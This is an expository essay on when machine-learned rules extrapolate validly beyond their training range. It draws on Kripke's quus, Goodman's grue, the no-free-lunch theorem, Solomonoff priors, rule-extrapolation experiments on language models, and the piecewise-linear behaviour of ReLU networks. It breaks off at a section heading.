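# Extrapolation beyond training cases: when a learned rule still gives valid outputs

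## What it means to apply a rule beyond its training cases

Extrapolation means applying a learned rule to inputs outside the region its training examples came from. Statisticians do it when they extend a trend line past the last measurement. Machine learning systems do it whenever they are given a case unlike their training examples. The rule nearly always produces an answer, but the form of the answer gives little hint of whether it is right.

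Take five points. At x = 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2, the values of y are 1, 1.5625, 2.25, 3.0625 and 4. The obvious formula is y = x². But this one fits too:

y = x² + (x − 1)(x − 1.25)(x − 1.5)(x − 1.75)(x − 2)

At each of the five points, one of the bracketed factors is zero, so the extra term is zero and the fit is exact. Between the points, the two formulas differ by less than 0.004, but at x = 10 the first gives 100 and the second about 44,279.

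The second formula is contrived, and most people would reject it on sight, but the same problem arises with simple formulas. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares x² with 4^(x−1). These agree exactly at x = 1 and x = 2 and differ by at most about 0.27 in between, but they give 9 and 16 at x = 3, and 100 and 262,144 at x = 10. If each measurement has random noise of typical size 0.2, a few points between 1 and 2 are not enough to tell the formulas apart reliably.

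More points would help here. Aguilar and colleagues prove a ceiling on how well any method can choose between two such rules from n noisy points: its success rate, under whichever rule it handles worse, is at most Φ(√n·ε/2σ), where ε is the typical gap between the rules on the interval, σ is the size of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. For this pair the ceiling is about 82% with four points and practically 100% with a hundred. But a rival that hugs x² more closely brings the ceiling down again, and for any interval there are infinitely many rivals as close as one likes. (Philosophers have a version of the problem with no noise in it, where examples fail to fix even the rule of addition.)

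The *intended rule* is the one that generates the right answers, or the one the trainer had in mind. The *fitted rule* is the function that the trained system computes. The *training range* is the region of inputs that the training examples came from, here the interval from 1 to 2. An answer for an input inside this range, such as x = 1.6, is *interpolation*, and an answer for an input outside it, such as x = 10, is *extrapolation*. The fitted rule may match the intended rule everywhere, or only in the training range.

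### How a network gets its fitted rule

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes learning as selection, in which a learner scores a set of candidate rules on data and keeps one that scores well. In a neural network, the candidates are the possible settings of its *weights*, the numbers that determine how strongly its computing units influence one another. The units are arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer.

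The smallest network has one weight, w, and computes w times x. Suppose the training example has input 2 and correct output 4, and w starts at 1. The network outputs 2, so the squared error is 4. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2(wx − y)x, which is −8. The training program subtracts a small fraction of the slope, say a tenth, from w, so w becomes 1.8. Now the output is 3.6 and the squared error is 0.16. Training a large network makes the same kind of adjustment to billions of weights, using an immense number of examples.

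Only the training inputs enter this calculation. The error at x = 1,000 plays no part in it, yet the finished network is a piece of arithmetic and returns a number for 1,000 as readily as for 2. (What sort of number depends on the network's design, which matters a good deal for fitted curves.)

A *language model* is a network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example "The capital of Germany is", after which the most likely token should be "Berlin". To write a paragraph, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Most leading models use a design called the *transformer*, which turns each token into a list of numbers and updates that list, layer by layer, with information from other tokens. A mechanism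 called attention sets how much each of the other tokens contributes to the update.

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text and then *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on material chosen for a purpose. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), the common supervised form of fine-tuning is the same next-token training on a smaller and better dataset. Other methods reward good outputs and penalize bad ones. After any of this training, the model still produces token probabilities that add up to one, so it can always output some token, whatever the input. A model can learn to reply "I don't know", but that reply also comes from the fitted rule and may not appear on unfamiliar inputs.

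### What a held-out score covers

The usual check is to keep some examples out of training and measure the error on those. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool in Seldin's book, justifies this check when the held-out cases and the future cases are independent draws from the same source. The chance that the error rate measured on n cases is off by more than ε is then at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 cases, the chance of being off by more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand. This bound holds for any network, provided nobody used the held-out cases to build or choose it.

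A held-out score is a reliable guide to new cases only if they come from the same source as the sample. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives the example of someone trying to learn the quality of coffees from a sample that contains no cheap ones. They have no chance of learning how good cheap coffee is. Zhao (2026) proves the general version in *From Approximation to Emergence*, and the proof can be illustrated with two worlds that differ only in that all cheap coffee is good in one and bad in the other. The sample looks the same in both worlds, so the learner arrives at the same rule and the same held-out score. For each cheap coffee, that rule must be wrong in one of the two worlds. Its error rates on cheap coffee in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so in at least one world the rate is 50% or more. If a tenth of the coffees the learner later meets are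 cheap, its errors on them add at least five percentage points to its overall error rate in that world.

The proof assumes that the answers in the missing region could be anything. In practice, something usually constrains them, such as a law of physics, a symmetry, or the definition of an arithmetic operation. Building the right constraint into a learner can let it extrapolate well when it otherwise might not.

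Aguilar and colleagues show both outcomes with images of lymph-node tissue. They trained a network to separate tumor from normal tissue on slides from three hospitals. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen tumor image above a randomly chosen normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was about 0.998 on images like the training ones, but 0.754 at a hospital that stained its slides differently. The researchers then used a physical model of how dyes absorb light to redraw every image in one common set of stain colors, which raised the AUC at the new hospital to 0.984. A random recoloring of the same mathematical form gave 0.631, worse than no recoloring, so recoloring alone did not produce the gain. The correction relied on knowledge about dyes, and the need for it could not be seen from the first network's score of 0.998.

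### Where the training range ends

The edge of the training range is easy to see on a number line, but it is harder to see when each example has many features, and researchers define it differently. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) notes that people rarely define extrapolation formally. It uses a box around the training data, so an input is outside if any one of its features is larger or smaller than every value of that feature in training. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) uses the *convex hull*, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points, like a rubber band around pins on a board. By that definition, it counts nearly every new input as extrapolation when there are many features.

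A short calculation shows why, even with the roomier box. Take 1,000 training examples whose features vary independently. The probability that a new example's value for one feature falls between the training minimum and maximum is 999/1,001. With 1,000 features, the probability that all of them do is (999/1,001)^1,000, or about 13.5%. With 10,000 features, it is about two in a billion. Real features, such as neighboring pixels, are far from independent, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, a definition that puts almost every new photograph outside the range, including those the network labels correctly, does not separate hard cases from easy ones.

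Here, the training range means everything that the process behind the training examples could have produced. Mathematicians call this the *support* of the training distribution, and *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) defines the problem in the same way. A new photograph taken with the same camera in the same streets is inside the range. An *out-of-distribution* input is of a kind that the process would never, or almost never, produce. The term is loose. As *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, it indicates that conditions differ but not what changed.

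A point just outside the region spanned by the training examples can be easier to predict than a point inside it, if the outside point is close to many examples and the inside point is close to few. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) adds, however, that points outside are generally harder to predict.

### Well-formed outputs and valid outputs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A language model that answered without working through intermediate steps gave "sugar cube". It then justified this answer line by line, claiming, for example, that a white sugar cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A model that worked through several candidates before replying gave "coffee bean".

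Both outputs are *well-formed* because each offers an object as the solution, which is the right kind of reply to a riddle. Only "coffee bean" is *valid*, meaning that it agrees with the intended rule and, where the rule is about the world, with the world. Similarly, 262,144 is a well-formed answer but the wrong number if the curve was x². Well-formedness is often easy to check, but a system can pass that check every time and still get the substance wrong, so it matters which property a check has established.

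### Closure, and what it certifies

Some properties of an output can be proved in advance, most simply by using closure. A set S is *closed* under an operation ∗ if, for every a and b in S, the result a ∗ b is also in S.

The natural numbers (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on) are closed under addition, meaning that the sum of any two, however large, is also a natural number. They are not closed under subtraction, because 1 − 2 = −1, which is not a natural number. Many subtractions, such as 5 − 3, do give a natural number, but closure requires every pair to do so.

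The even numbers are also closed under addition. An even number is twice some whole number, so any two can be written as 2j and 2k. Their sum is 2j + 2k = 2(j + k), which is again twice a whole number. This holds for numbers of any size, so the guarantee extends far beyond any list of examples. For instance, 14 + 8 must be even, so a system that answers 23 must be wrong. But closure doesn't determine which even number the sum is, so the wrong answer 24 would pass this check.

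Closure does not even identify the operation. The even numbers are also closed under a rule that returns 2 for every pair of inputs, but that rule is useless for addition. The proof above also applies only to true addition. A network that approximates addition may output 21.7 for 14 + 8, even though both inputs are even. To certify that the network's outputs stay in the set, we have to prove closure for the fitted rule or build the system so that it can only produce members of the set.

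When closure does hold, it extends to any number of steps by mathematical induction. A running total of even numbers starts with one even number, so it is even at first. If the total is even after n numbers, then by closure it is still even after adding another. The total is therefore even after any number of additions, and there is no need to test long sums. A property that every step preserves in this way is called an *invariant*.

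Induction requires a step to preserve the property for every member of the set, so a good test record on single steps is not enough. If a learned step is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of getting 100 steps right in a row is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. The training range may also not be closed under the step, which means the step can turn inputs inside the range into a result outside it. For example, 60 + 70 = 130, so a network trained to add two numbers from 0 to 99 can get an input outside its training range when it adds a third number to its own result.

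A *certificate* is a proof or check that an output has a stated property, made without relying on the system's own confidence. When a system adds two numbers, checking that the answer is even when it should be is a weak certificate, because a wrong answer can also be even. Subtracting one number from the answer and checking that the result equals the other is a complete certificate, if the subtraction is reliable.

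Four questions apply to any case of extrapolation: what was extended, how far, what output it gave, and what could confirm that output. In the opening example of two formulas, a curve fitted between x = 1 and x = 2 was extended to x = 10, which is eight times the width of that interval beyond its edge. Either formula gives a well-formed number there. No amount of agreement within that interval could confirm the number, but one measurement at x = 3, where the formulas differ by 7 and the noise is 0.2, would rule out at least one of them.

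## Plus and quus: why examples alone do not fix a rule

The best-known version of the problem for addition comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A skeptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls *quus*:

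x quus y = x + y if both x and y are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

If so, the right answer was 5, and Jones has just made a mistake. Plus and quus agree on all 3,249 pairs of numbers from 0 to 56, so none of her past sums counts against the suggestion. The skeptic doesn't need 57 in particular, because everyone has a largest number they have ever added, and the threshold can be set just above it.

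The skeptic accepts that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but questions whether Jones meant addition by "plus". Even if she has a perfect memory and knows every fact about her past behavior and thoughts, the skeptic still asks which of those facts makes it true that she meant addition. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, puts the argument in two premises: no fact about her settles that she meant addition rather than quaddition, and if no fact settles it, then it isn't true that she meant addition.

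The same doubt applies if Jones learned a method rather than a list of sums. Say that to add x and y, she counts out x marbles, counts out y more, combines the heaps and counts the total. She also learned "count" from a finite number of cases, so she may have meant *quount*, which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 for any heap made by joining two heaps, one of which has 57 or more marbles. A further rule for using the word "count" would raise the same doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists ten kinds of fact that the skeptic considers and rejects, and much of the case against them relies on this regress.

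Kripke thought the quus hypothesis was wild and no doubt false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he endorsed neither the skeptical argument nor the solution he drew from Wittgenstein.

A trained network's fitted rule is a fixed calculation, so anyone can find out what it gives for 68 + 57 by running it. But the skeptic's question still applies to the intended rule.

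### Grue, and how it differs

Nelson Goodman had posed a similar puzzle about predictions in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He asked why some generalizations gain support from their instances and others do not. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is some reason to think that all copper does, but if one man in a room is a third son, that is no reason to think that all the men in the room are. Goodman showed that the grammatical form of the statements cannot explain the difference.

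A thing is *grue* if it is green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after t will be blue.

Goodman argues that whether the definition of "grue" mentions a date depends on which words a language treats as basic, so the date is not a reason to rule the word out. He uses a companion word, *bleen*, for things that are examined before t and blue, or not examined before t and green. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", "green" is defined as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", so "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains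 that the two languages are symmetrical, so nothing in their grammar or meanings marks one pair of words as fit for prediction.

Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*, which favors the green hypothesis because people have made far more predictions with "green" than with "grue". This is a fair description of how people choose, but it gives no reason to expect that emeralds not yet examined will be green.

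The quus problem is about what someone meant, unlike Goodman's grue problem, which is about what will happen. Goodman takes the meanings of "green" and "grue" as settled, so anyone can find out which prediction was right by digging up an emerald after t. No such observation would establish what Jones meant. *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of "Grue"* (1993) quotes Kripke using Goodman's word to pose his own question. He asked how anyone can rule out that by "green" he had always meant grue, in which case he should now call the sky, not grass, "green".

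Machine learning can run into both problems. Goodman's problem applies to a weather model trained on past storms, because the next storm will show whether the model's rule was right. When a developer trains a model on examples of "helpful" replies, there is also a question of which rule the developer meant the examples to convey.

### Replies to the skeptic

Many people's first thought is that Jones means plus because she has a *disposition* to say 125 if asked, just as a glass has a disposition to break when struck. But Jones's dispositions don't cover every sum. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, and the skeptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also cover cases that will never arise. A glass would break if struck near Alpha Centauri, even though it would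 decay long before it got there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reports Paul Boghossian's answer that the glass could be the same physical object in both places, while Jones might need a brain the size of the universe. What she would do with such a brain is no more evidence of what she means now than of her chances of becoming world chess champion.

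Mistakes are a worse problem for this reply, because they arise with small numbers too. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 to 19 + 19. If she means whatever function her answers follow, then 28 is correct. Jared Warren proposes to count only answers that people give when clearheaded, and to require that the share of answers other than the sum shrink toward zero as the number of questions grows. That deals with slips, but it doesn't rule out that Jones means some quus-like function and consistently gives the sum by mistake. Kripke adds that a disposition is a fact about what someone *would* say, but the question was what they *should* say. A network would have the same problem if its own outputs defined the rule it was supposed to follow, since it could then never be wrong.

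Kripke argues that simplicity does not answer the skeptic, although it looks more promising because quus needs a special clause and plus does not. As the course handout *The paradox and the solution* (2020) explains his argument, simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses when there is a fact that we cannot observe directly, such as whether electrons exist. The skeptic claims that there is no such fact about what Jones means.

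Even where there is such a fact, simplicity depends on the language. A language could have two basic words, "quus" and a companion for the function that gives 5 when both numbers are below 57 and their sum otherwise. Its speakers would have to define plus as "quus when both numbers are below 57, and the companion otherwise", so for them plus would be more complicated than quus.

David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things which share them really are alike. Other things being equal, a word refers to the most natural candidate. Quadding, he wrote, is "worse by a disjunction". If properties can be ranked this way, "green" is a better candidate than "grue". Boghossian doubts that the argument carries over to arithmetic, since he sees no obvious sense of "natural" that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Lewis's view also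 makes it hard to explain how Jones knows what she means without first studying which functions are natural.

Kripke's Wittgenstein instead gives up the search for a fact about Jones. On this view, other people may say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough and her errors look like slips in a shared procedure (28 for 19 + 19, say, but not 5 for 68 + 57). This practice is useful because, for example, a shopper who wants five apples needs to know which grocers count in the usual way. But the community has also worked only a finite number of sums, so its past agreement fits both plus and countless other rules. Someone also has to judge whether Jones's answers "agree" with everyone else's, which seems to require the kind of standard of correctness that the skeptic has already rejected.

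In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) point out that the community reply helps language models less than it helps people. Other speakers keep correcting Jones for as long as she uses the word, but a model under test is checked only against a benchmark, which the paper describes as a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases. A community's practice may also settle which answer counts as correct without explaining what ability produces it.

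None of these replies has won general acceptance. For extrapolation, though, the skeptic's weaker premise is enough, and few dispute it: past cases alone are compatible with many rules. (Mathematicians meet this too, when a conjecture fails after a very long run of confirmed cases.)

### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 David Wolpert proved a result about learning methods that turns this premise into arithmetic. Take all yes-or-no functions of three bits. There are eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111, and each can have the output 0 or 1, which makes 2⁸ = 256 functions. Suppose that a learner has seen these six cases:

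000 → 0, 001 → 1, 010 → 1, 011 → 0, 100 → 1, 101 → 0

Each case rules out half of the remaining functions, so four are left. They agree on every case seen so far. For the unseen inputs 110 and 111, they give 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1.

A person would probably notice that the output is 1 when the number of ones is odd, and would predict 0 for 110 and 1 for 111. Both predictions are right under one of the four functions, one is right under two of them, and neither is right under the last, so the average is one right out of two. A quus-like rule, which follows the odd-number pattern except that it gives 1 whenever the first two bits are both 1, has the same average, as does tossing a coin. Wolpert's theorem covers functions of any size and every learning method. Averaged over all possible functions with equal weight, all methods make the same proportion of errors on inputs outside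 the training examples.

The equal weight is a much stronger assumption than it looks. Choosing one of the 256 functions at random, with equal chances, is the same as tossing a fair coin for each of the eight outputs. Six tosses tell us nothing about the other two. The theorem therefore describes a world in which unseen cases have no connection with seen ones, and it is no surprise that nobody can learn in such a world. (Held-out scores would still be honest there. They would come out near 50% on new inputs.)

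The usual reply is that real-world functions are not drawn uniformly at random. A function of 20 bits has 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a full table of its outputs takes 1,048,576 bits. Because there are far fewer short descriptions than functions, fewer than one function in a thousand has a description at least 11 bits shorter than its table in any given language. Yet "1 if the number of ones is odd" fits on one line, as do many of the rules that people find useful in arithmetic and physics, and a uniform draw would almost never produce any of them.

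This reply convincingly shows that a method can do better than random guessing if its preferences suit the functions that actually occur. Those preferences are its *inductive bias*, which makes a learner favor one rule over others that fit the same examples. But the evidence that certain rules are more common in the world comes from cases already seen. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no general argument can show that inferences from past to future will not mislead us, and the reply to Wolpert does not provide one.

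### What a preference for short programs can justify

Ray Solomonoff gave the preference for simple rules an exact form in the 1960s. His scheme gives every explanation that a computer program could express a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program. It then predicts using all of them, shifting weight toward those that predicted the data well. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but the scheme is a useful ideal.

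Suppose the shortest program for plus takes 20 bits and the one for quus takes 30 (the numbers are invented). Plus then starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of quus. Both programs get all 3,249 sums of two numbers below 57 right, so these examples leave the ratio unchanged. The preference for plus comes entirely from the starting weights. In a programming language where quus takes 20 bits and plus takes 30, the same examples leave quus ahead by 1,024 to 1.

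If a program can describe the source of the data, the predictions of Solomonoff's scheme are guaranteed to converge on the true probabilities, whichever positive weights it starts with. This works because the data keep coming, and 68 + 57 = 125 rules out quus as soon as it appears in the sequence. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, adapted the scheme to a model that first trains on one kind of text and then receives a prompt that its training source would never produce. They found that the guarantee no longer holds in this setting, because several explanations fit even an unlimited amount of training data. The answer to the prompt therefore depends on the starting weights.

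Inside the training range, a rule's simplicity can help guarantee its accuracy. If a rule of at most 100 bits fits 10,000 randomly drawn examples perfectly, then with 99% confidence its error rate on further draws from the same source is below 1%. This holds for any language used to measure the rule's length, including the quus language, as long as the language was fixed before anyone saw the examples. Outside the training range, the choice of language can determine which answer the simplest rule gives.

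The shortest rule can also be the wrong one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a *shortcut* as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on all the training data but is shorter. Suppose a learner is trained on clock arithmetic, but only on cases that don't go past 12, such as "three hours after 4 o'clock is 7 o'clock". Ordinary addition fits all of these cases and is shorter than the intended rule, which needs a quus-like clause about starting again at 1 after 12. A learner that prefers short rules will choose addition, and will then answer that five hours after 9 o'clock is 14 o'clock instead of 2 o'clock.

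So a preference for short programs is a sensible bet if the intended rule is short in the language used, and theorems support the bet in that case. Supporting the assumption that the rule is short requires evidence about the task, such as the dye model that helped Aguilar and colleagues' tissue classifier.

### Prompts that break a rule

In their 2024 paper, Mészáros and colleagues mainly tested which rules real networks carry beyond their training. They trained small models on strings that obey two rules. One set contained strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, in which all the a's come first and the number of a's equals the number of b's. They then gave the models prompts such as bbaab, which already breaks the rule about order. No continuation can repair that, but adding one a makes the numbers equal. The researchers called it *rule extrapolation* when a model followed the rule that could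 still be satisfied.

They compared the transformer with four other designs. The LSTM, an older design, reads one token at a time and updates a running memory. The xLSTM is a recent extension of the LSTM, and the newer Mamba also carries a running state. The fourth, a simple linear baseline, learned almost nothing. The table gives the percentage of completed prompts that followed the unbroken rule, averaged over five training runs. "Chance" is the score for choosing every token at random.

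| Rule to keep | Rule broken by the prompt | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of a's | Starts with b | 50.0 | 86.2 | 67.9 | 59.1 | 44.5 |
| Even number of a's | b's before a's | 50.0 | 100 | 100 | 95.9 | 6.7 |
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | a's before b's | 15.4 | 37.6 | 43.8 | 29.6 | 65.7 |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | a's, then b's, then c's | 0.3 | 6.8 | 11.6 | 9.9 | 18.7 |
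| Square brackets paired and nested | Parentheses paired and nested | 12.7 | 54.3 | 68.9 | 64.4 | 98.0 |
| Square brackets paired | Parentheses paired | 12.7 | 100 | 76.7 | 68.4 | 98.0 |

The LSTM did best, or tied for best, when the rule was about even numbers, and the transformer did best in most other cases. The transformer had not learned the even-number rule, since it kept that rule only 15.8% of the time on ordinary prompts from the second language. Its low scores in the top two rows therefore do not show a failure to extrapolate.

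The third row is more informative. All four designs in the table kept both rules every time on ordinary prompts, but their scores on the broken prompts ranged from 29.6% to 65.7%. The transformer scored highest even though its error on held-out text was slightly higher than that of the others, so a developer who picked the model with the lowest held-out error would have rejected it. The exact order may not be reliable, because results varied a good deal between runs (the transformer's standard deviation in that row was about 16 points). The researchers also reported the highest accuracy reached for each rule, which makes all the models look better.

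They also watched a transformer learn the a-and-b language. It first came to favor any string with the a's before the b's, and only later narrowed these down to strings with equal numbers of each. The researchers take the order rule to be simpler, so they read this as a sign of a built-in preference for simplicity. The evidence fits that reading, but it comes from one language, and they compared the rules' simplicity only informally.

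It is also debatable whether equal numbers are the right response to bbaab. An undated research proposal, *Solomonoff-like rule extrapolation in a simple programming language*, compares the task to a software contract that specifies only what a program must do with inputs that can still become valid strings. For any other input, a program can print anything, or never stop, and still satisfy the contract. Mészáros and colleagues concede that they chose rule extrapolation because it seems rational or at least desirable, without a proof that it is, so a high score in the table means that a model continued the string as the researchers would have.

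Later work found such differences within a single design. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes 79 transformers that learned to turn English statements into questions. For "The dog is asleep", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. All the training examples were like this, and every model reached perfect accuracy on them. The two rules give different results for a sentence such as "The dog that has eaten is asleep", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Has the dog that eaten is asleep?" On test sentences that separated the rules, the models fell into two clusters, one for each rule. The clusters resemble a plus group and a quus group, except that a few well-chosen sentences are enough to tell them apart, because the researchers already knew which two rules to look for.

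Barman and colleagues argue that passing such a test only adds to a finite list of successes. The models they trained on addition were nearly perfect at familiar lengths, but their accuracy fell sharply beyond them. They propose asking a model to state the general function behind a problem, and testing separately whether it can apply that function to new numbers. They used 214 school-level word problems, each paired with a variant that has the same structure but a different story and quantities. People already agree on how to use "+" in a formula, and a calculator can evaluate the model's formula for 68 and 57 without relying on the model, although a skeptic could still ask what the symbols mean.

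## Curves fitted on an interval and continued outside it

A network that fits a curve with one input variable can be small enough to work out by hand, including its outputs past the last training example. Many networks consist of *ReLUs* (rectified linear units), which add a constant to a weighted sum of their inputs and output the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. With one input, the graph of a ReLU's output is a flat line that bends into a sloping one.

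Three ReLUs are enough for a rough copy of x² between 0 and 3:

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2)

At x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the network gives 0, 1, 4 and 9, which match x². Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on, so the slope is 1. The second unit switches on at x = 1 and raises the slope to 3, and the third switches on at x = 2 and raises it to 5. No units switch on or off after that, so the slope stays at 5. At x = 6, the network gives 24, but x² is 36.

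Mirror-image units can do the same for negative inputs, and extra units make the pieces shorter. The last piece before x = 3 then gets steeper, with a slope close to 6, the slope of x² at that point. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, describe such a network, trained on x² over [−3, 3], and put its continuation at about 6x − 9. That gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 591 instead of 10,000 at x = 100. The gap is (x − 3)², which grows without limit.

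Deeper networks behave the same way. A second layer adds broken lines together, which gives another broken line, and then replaces the negative parts with zero, which only adds bends. The number of pieces is finite however many layers there are. With several inputs, the pieces are flat facets over regions with straight edges, and a straight path away from the origin crosses a finite number of edges before it enters a region it never leaves.

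More data inside the interval does not change this. Rocha and colleagues trained networks of twelve ReLUs on x², using between 5 and 150 evenly spaced points. With more points, the error inside the interval fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra points mostly helped training place the bends better, but gave no information about where the curve should bend after x = 3.

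Networks with smoother units also extrapolate poorly. Many transformers use the GELU, a rounded version of the ReLU. A network of 64 GELUs trained on the same interval gave about 1,100 at x = 200, where x² is 40,000. With sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, the network's output flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

### When the straight line is right

The absolute value |x| equals max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so two ReLUs can compute it exactly. Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on an interval around the corner at zero extends the function beyond that interval with practically no error. They give two conditions for such success. *Representability* means that the network can compute the intended rule exactly, which no ReLU network can do for x². *Observability* means that the training data determine which of the network's possible functions is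 the right one. If a network is trained on |x| only between 1 and 3, the data all lie on the line y = x and give no indication of the corner at zero. Similarly, a network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but after training on only three of them it will not produce the other forty-seven.

Data from a bounded interval cannot by itself meet the second condition. The function |x| + max(0, x − 5) also needs only a few ReLUs and agrees with |x| on [−3, 3], but at x = 100 it gives 195 instead of 100. Like quus, it departs from the expected rule past a threshold, which here is 5. If the network starts with such a bend, training does not remove it, because a unit that is off for every training example has no effect on the training error. The correct extension of |x| therefore also depends on an inductive bias against extra bends outside the data.

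There is good evidence that ReLU networks tend to extrapolate in straight lines. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that along directions from the origin, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the networks' outputs just outside the training range. They also proved that the slope quickly approaches a constant for very wide networks with one hidden layer. If the intended rule is linear, such a network converges on the right rule everywhere as the number of examples grows, provided that the examples cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some input variables took only negative values in training.

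The networks failed on squares, square roots and cosines. Changing their units helped when the new units resembled the target function. Two-layer networks with squaring units extended a quadratic rule well, but four-layer ones did not, because squaring a square gives a fourth power.

Xu and colleagues used the same idea to explain why some networks that work on graphs, such as road maps, cope with graphs larger than any in training. To find the shortest route to a town, one can add each road's length to the distance already known for the town at its other end, and take the smallest total. If the designer builds in the step of taking the smallest, the network only has to learn the addition, which is linear. (Designers can also build in a symmetry or the conservation of energy.)

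### What universal approximation promises

The *universal approximation theorem*, versions of which date from 1989, does not rule out these failures, though it can sound as if it does. For any continuous function, any closed and bounded region and any tolerance, some network stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the region.

A straight piece of width h can approximate x² to within h²/8, so an error of at most 0.01 requires pieces no wider than about 0.28. The interval from −3 to 3 needs 22 such pieces, and the interval from −100 to 100 needs 708. A network with enough units exists in both cases, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will find it, and examples from [−3, 3] contain no information about where to put the bends near x = 80.

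The region has to be bounded because no ReLU network can stay within a fixed distance of x² on the whole number line. The network's last piece is a straight line, so its distance from x² grows without limit. Adding layers or units can move the point where this piece begins but can't eliminate the piece.

### Confidence far from the data

Classifiers can also become more confident as inputs move away from the training data. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Far enough from the origin, each score in a ReLU network changes at a constant rate along a straight path outward from the origin. Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their scores is half the distance from the origin. At distance 2, the gap is 1 and the favored class has a probability of 73%. At distance 20, the gap is 10 and the probability is 99.995%, even though the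 network had no training data there.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that under a very mild condition on the weights, these networks become highly confident far from the training data in almost every direction. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards doesn't prevent this. They contrasted ReLU networks with an older design, the radial basis function network, whose scores depend on distances from the training examples. Far from all the examples, those scores shrink to zero and the probabilities become nearly equal.

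The theorem matters less for images, as Hein and colleagues point out, because pixel values have a maximum and so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the origin. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) later found a very different pattern in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, which tested networks on eight datasets of images and text, using unfamiliar inputs such as sketches and distorted pictures. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to drift towards a constant, usually close to the best answer a network could give without using the input. For a classifier, that answer is the proportions of the classes in the training data. For a network that predicts a number and minimizes squared error, it is the average training answer, which for x² on [−3, 3] would be 3.

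Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the layers' internal signals. Training fits each layer's weights to the patterns that familiar inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs match those weights less well, so the signal weakens from layer to layer, and the output comes to depend mostly on the constants that each unit adds. In the networks they examined, these constants alone produced an output close to the best answer that ignores the input.

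A developer can make use of this. In one experiment, the network predicted a reward of 1 for choosing the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind choice earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so a network that falls back on the best constant will abstain. But the drift is only a tendency. It failed, for example, on images that someone had altered to mislead the network, and Kang and colleagues could not fully characterize when it occurs. A fallback value can also hide a failure. As Rocha and colleagues point out, a plausible average arouses less suspicion than a wildly large number. (Some weather models fall back towards familiar values in a similar way.)

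Different networks behave differently outside their training range. A network that predicts a number from a few inputs, with unbounded output, tends to continue in a straight line. Networks with many inputs often drift towards a constant. These continuations can follow the intended rule only where that rule is also a straight line or a constant.

### An experiment with a repeating rule

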